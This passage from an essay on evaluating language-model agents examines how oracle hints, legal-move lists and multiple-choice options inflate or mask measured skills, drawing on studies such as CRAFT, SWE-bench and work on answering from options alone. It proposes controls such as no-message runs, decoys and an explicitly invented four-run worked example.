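Evaluators could combine the two approaches by supplying the agent's beliefs and leaving its actions free. In STOCKTAKE, they could show the agent the oracle's probabilities for each hidden condition every week, along with how long each condition usually lasts, and let it place its own orders. If Grok and DeepSeek still did worse than the simple rule, the problem would be how they act. If their costs fell sharply, much of the loss would have come from misjudging the situation, even though they named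 most of the disruptions.

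## What the cases share and what a restricted score shows about capability

Evaluators usually isolate one skill by supplying something else the agent needs. The cases differ in what evaluators supply, whether the agent can ignore it, and what it reveals.

| Evaluation | What the agent gets | Restriction | Skill to isolate | What the help gives away | Comparison run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | Up to five oracle moves | Soft | The Directors' communication | Moves towards the hidden target | 15 Director models with one Builder |
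| Peng and colleagues' sorting game | A check on each proposed action | Mostly hard | Deduction or communication | Nothing beyond the agent's own clues | No verifier, no communication |
| SocialGrid | The next step of a shortest route | Soft | Spotting impostors | Nothing about roles, but it affects what crewmates see | Navigation without the planner |
| LUMINA | The next subgoal, the current state or a pruned history | Soft | Planning, state tracking, handling a long history | Nothing hidden | All six configurations |
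| Jericho | All valid commands | Hard | Choosing between commands | Unseen objects, solutions to puzzles | Agents that write their own commands |
| ChessArena | All legal moves | Soft | Strategy, apart from the rules | Only what the rules imply | The same positions without the list |
| SWE-bench | The files that the real fix changed | Hard | Repair, apart from search | The location of the bug | Files from a text search |
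| The Collaboration Gap | Nothing | None | Collaboration | Nothing | The same mazes with one agent |
| STOCKTAKE | Nothing | None | Acting on evidence | Nothing | A program with the same readings |

CRAFT's main experiments vary the Directors but give the Builder both messages and a list, so they can't show how well the Builder would do with the list alone.

### What a restricted score supports

A restricted score is the right measure if the agent will also have the supplied part when it is deployed. A delivery robot with a route planner is in much the same position as a SocialGrid crewmate with the planner on, and some bug reports identify the faulty file, as SWE-bench's oracle condition does.

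The score also allows comparisons between models that receive the same kind of help. Nath and colleagues kept the Builder the same and found that teams completed between 27% and 72% of the structure on average, depending on which model played the Directors. But the same help can benefit one model more than another. A list of legal chess moves kept Qwen3-8B from constantly making illegal moves but made almost no difference to o3.

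If supplying a skill raises the score a lot, the lack of that skill was limiting the agent. A small gain is harder to interpret, because a second weakness may prevent the agent from using the help. For example, GPT-4o couldn't use LUMINA's planning hint until it was also given the current state.

### What it leaves open

A restricted score doesn't show how often the agent would succeed unaided. An agent that recognises a good move on a list of five may never find it among 105 legal placements. The oracle also recalculates its list after every mistake, so the agent can carry on without noticing the mistake. When acting freely, it would have to notice the error and decide whether to undo it.

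Nor is the score a ceiling, as the results from SWE-agent and ChessArena showed.

Oracle moves make progress by definition, so oracle adherence would correlate with progress even if the Builder simply trusted the list. The correlation of 0.962 that Nath and colleagues report therefore doesn't confirm, as they take it to, that adherence reflects how well the Directors communicate.

### How side demands can hide a skill

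The case for supplying part of a task draws on research with children. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when they hear its name, long before they can say it, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. Hu and Frank (2024) apply this idea to language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. A task demand is a feature of a test that creates difficulty unrelated to the ability researchers want to measure. Removing a task demand is different from making the test easier. For example, larger numbers make an arithmetic problem harder, while turning it into a story adds a demand on reading.

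Hu and Frank tested 13 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On reasoning problems, they compared free production, in which the model writes an answer, with forced choice, in which they checked whether the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the alternatives. On grammar, they either asked the model which of two sentences was more correct or compared the probabilities it gave to the sentences.

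The method with fewer demands generally produced higher scores, and the gap tended to be smaller for larger models. The link between the gap and model size was statistically significant in three of the four kinds of task. The method also revealed abilities earlier in the training of one model, OLMo 7B.

By the same logic, a Builder that miscounts layers can hide a Director's skill at describing blocks. But Hu and Frank remove a demand from the model whose ability they measure, while CRAFT's list removes one from the Builder when the Director is the agent under test. The list can also replace part of the Director's work.

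Guessing could also explain some of the pattern in the reasoning tasks. Suppose one model knows 10% of the answers, another knows 90%, and both guess between two options when they don't know. They would score 10% and 90% in free production, and 55% and 95% in forced choice. Hu and Frank measure the gap as a difference in log odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers), which would be 2.4 for the weak model and 0.7 for the strong one, although neither has any hidden knowledge. The grammar test avoids this problem because the model chooses between two sentences under both methods. The gap also shrank with model size on that test, but the evidence was weaker (*p* = 0.046).

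One of their tasks shows how forced choice can also overstate a model's ability. In one problem, a coat and a chair cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model has to find the coat's price. A model passed if it gave the correct answer, $1.50, a higher probability than the tempting one, $3. Small models passed slightly more often than not, but they gave much higher probability to odd answers other than these two.

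### Answering from the options alone

Multiple-choice tests are the best-studied example of supplied answers. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge with four options per question, where chance is 25%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, it scored 41%, where chance is 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options, which may have made them easier to tell apart from the right ones. Chandak and colleagues note that a model doesn't necessarily use clues in the options when it can also see the question.

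Models can do this without special training. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options, and all of them beat chance. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a test of grade-school science. In one case, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine as the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. The engine was correct because the hidden question asked which item could demonstrate a reaction that releases heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is equally correct, the model wrongly chose the bottle.

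Balepur and colleagues argue that answering correctly without seeing the question isn't always a flaw, because models often worked out what the question must have been. On ARC, a model's guess at the question matched the original 83% of the time when it answered correctly and 9% of the time when it answered wrongly.

That defence works if the evaluator wants to measure general reasoning, but less well if the test is of communication. A Builder that infers the Directors' likely goal from five candidates may have reasoned well, but its success isn't evidence that the Directors described anything well.

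The equivalent of a no-message control is to withhold the evidence but keep the options. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) reports such a test for questions about videos. Without the video, models kept about half of their accuracy on average, though they would have got some of those answers right by guessing.

### Choosing compared with answering freely

Other researchers keep the question and remove the options. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they answered freely. To allow for lucky guesses, Raman and colleagues calculate

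*E* = (*A*_options − 1/*k*) − *A*_free · (*k* − 1)/*k*,

where each *A* is an accuracy and *k* is the number of options. *E* is the amount by which the real multiple-choice score exceeds that of a model that knows only what it can produce freely and guesses the rest.

The formula greatly changes how two recent results look. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, asked 12 models 2,576 medical questions with and without the options. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) makes the same comparison for 11 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. All of these questions have four options. The third column gives the score expected from the free answers plus guessing.

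| Questions and models | Free answers | Free answers plus guessing | With options | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, average | 50.9% | 63.2% | 82.3% | 19.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond, average | 51% | 63% | 66% | 3 |
| GPQA-Diamond, best model | 77% | 83% | 91% | 8 |

On GPQA-Diamond, guessing explains most of the average gap. On the medical questions it explains less than half.

The remaining 19 points probably overstate how much the options helped models find the answer. Without the options, many questions written for multiple choice don't make clear what kind of answer is expected. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of their questions for reasons like this, while Nananukul and Kejriwal used all of theirs.

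Calculations have more clearly defined answers, but models still score higher when they are given options. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), models either chose an option or wrote a program to compute the answer. Multiple-choice scores were 12 to 27 points higher, even after the researchers corrected for chance and removed problems with faulty answer keys. Removing those problems raised the scores for computed answers by 6 to 18 points, but the multiple-choice scores by only 2 to 6. Models can apparently pick the official answer from a list of options even when that answer is wrong.

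### Hidden skill or elimination

Providing options also narrows the gap between larger and smaller models' scores. Nananukul and Kejriwal compared a larger and a smaller model from each of six developers. The larger ones led by 10.1 points on average with the options and by 13.4 without them. Hu and Frank's account would attribute the wider gap to the extra demand of producing an answer, which hurts smaller models more. Alternatively, smaller models might rely more on eliminating bad options.

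In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested for elimination, with the answers still visible, by combining the options of several questions about the same text into one list. A model that recognises the right answer should still find it, but one that relied on ruling out three weak options now also has to rule out answers to the other questions.

On a combined test with five reading-comprehension questions and a list of 20 options, the strongest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 92.3%, down from 95.5% on the ordinary test, while Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. The length of the list didn't cause these drops, because every text model did at least as well as on the ordinary test when the researchers filled the list with unrelated wrong options. So weaker models owed more of their scores to elimination, at least in this experiment, where models answered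 with little or no reasoning. The ranking also changed, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b going from 3.5 points ahead of Gemma 3 12B on the ordinary test to 2.1 points behind on the combined one.

Both accounts can be true of the same model. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) examines pruned models, which have had some of their weights removed to reduce the compute needed to run them. It reports that, of the accuracy they could have lost, the models lost 5% on multiple choice, 10% when they saw the candidates but had to write the answer, and 21% when they answered freely. The knowledge may have survived pruning, in which case multiple choice detects it correctly, but the multiple-choice score would still mislead someone who needs the model to write answers. CRAFT's Builder is closest to the middle condition, since it sees candidates but writes out its own command.

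### A worked example with four runs

Evaluators can test whether a list shows the Directors' skill or substitutes for it by running the same boards with and without messages, and with and without oracle moves. In the invented completion percentages below, the same Directors work with two different Builders.

| Builder and condition | No messages | Messages | Effect of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
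| Builder A, free action | 4 | 30 | +26 |
| Builder A, oracle moves | 52 | 64 | +12 |
| Builder B, free action | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| Builder B, oracle moves | 40 | 64 | +24 |

An evaluation that ran only oracle moves with messages would report 64% for both Builders. The Builders differ in the interaction, which is the effect of messages with the list minus their effect without it. For Builder A, the interaction is 12 − 26 = −14 points. The list provides much of the help that the messages gave without it, so the restricted test understates how much this Builder depends on them. For Builder B, the interaction is 24 − 4 = +20 points. This Builder can hardly turn a description into a legal command, so the Directors would look useless in free action, even though their messages help when the Builder has the list.

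An interaction also depends on whether effects are measured in absolute or relative terms. In free action, messages triple Builder B's completion, from 2% to 6%. With oracle moves, they raise it by 60%, from 40% to 64%. The relative effect of messages is therefore larger without the list, so reporting all four figures is safer than reporting the interaction alone.

Measuring an interaction precisely takes many games. In CRAFT, each model's completion score has a standard error of 3 to 6 points. If each of the four averages has a standard error of 5 points and the errors are independent, the interaction has a standard error of 10 points, so Builder A's −14 could be due to chance. Using the same boards in all four runs reduces the error, because differences in board difficulty partly cancel out. The no-message games involve no Directors, so evaluators need to run them only once per Builder,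 however many Director models they compare.

### Further controls

A program that picks moves from the list at random shows how high a score is possible with the list and no judgement. In CRAFT, such a program would place at least 20 correct blocks in 20 turns, or 86% of an average target, while the best team completed 72%. A Builder might therefore do better by ignoring the Directors and copying any move from the list. The difference between the program's score and a language model's score in the no-message run would show how much the Builder loses through its own mistakes.

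Adding decoys, which are legal but wrong moves, would make the choice depend more on the messages. A random pick always helps when all five options are oracle moves, but only 40% of the time when three of them are decoys. The decoys have to be tempting, because unrelated wrong options didn't hurt the models' performance in Eltahir and colleagues' experiment. A good decoy might be the block that a Director asked for, placed in the wrong corner. Even with tempting decoys, a no-message run is still needed, because Raman and colleagues found that reasoning models could beat chance on MMLU-Pro's harder options without seeing the question.

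Evaluators could also include some lists in which no move matches the messages, to test whether the Builder asks for clarification. Models often choose an answer even when the correct one is missing. When Eltahir and colleagues deleted correct answers from their combined lists and allowed models to leave questions unanswered, seven of eight open-weight models still answered 87% to 100% of the affected questions. In an ordinary multiple-choice format with "none of these" as an option, every model gave fewer false answers, but ten of eleven also rejected more questions that did have an answer. Evaluators would therefore need to count how often the Builder asks for clarification unnecessarily, as well as how often it fails to ask when no move matches.

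The order in which the Builder receives information also matters. Raman and colleagues found that multiple choice remained a good guide to free-answer performance when models could reason only before they saw the options. Similarly, a Builder could write down the move it thinks the Directors want before seeing the list. Evaluators could score that written move separately to see what the messages conveyed without the list's influence.

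Four other comparisons test particular features of the design:

- **Enforced restriction:** the Builder picks a candidate by number, which rules out copying errors and moves that aren't on the list. The difference from the soft version shows how much these affected the score.
- **Full list:** the oracle lists every verified move instead of a sample. If eight moves qualify and the list has room for five, a Director's correct request has a 3 in 8 chance of being left off.
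- **Second Builder:** a different model listens to the same Directors. If the ranking of the Directors changes, it depended on how well they suited GPT-4o-mini.
- **Free action:** the Builder gets messages and no list, which shows how the team performs without the oracle.

### Matching the design to the question

To compare speakers, evaluators can use an enforced list with decoys and report each team's gain over the no-message run. The list keeps the listener's mistakes from dominating the result, and the comparison with the no-message run removes the list's own contribution to the score.

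To find out whether a model has an ability at all, evaluators should remove as many other demands as possible, then check how much of the score remains when the model isn't given the evidence. Forced choice works well for this if neither chance nor the options alone can explain the result.

A developer deciding what to improve needs LUMINA's design, which supplies skills to the agent one at a time and in combination. Giving the agent a list of legal moves is enough to separate knowledge of a game's rules from strategy.

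An evaluation can show whether an agent will manage a job alone only if it lets the agent act freely, because the agent then has to find its own moves and deal with the consequences of its mistakes. If the job includes learning how an unfamiliar environment works, the evaluation also needs to allow open exploration.

An evaluator who wants to know the most an agent could achieve, for instance to judge how dangerous it might be, should give the agent the hints or files and still let it search, run tools and ignore the advice. The result would still be only a lower bound, since better help or better tools might raise it.
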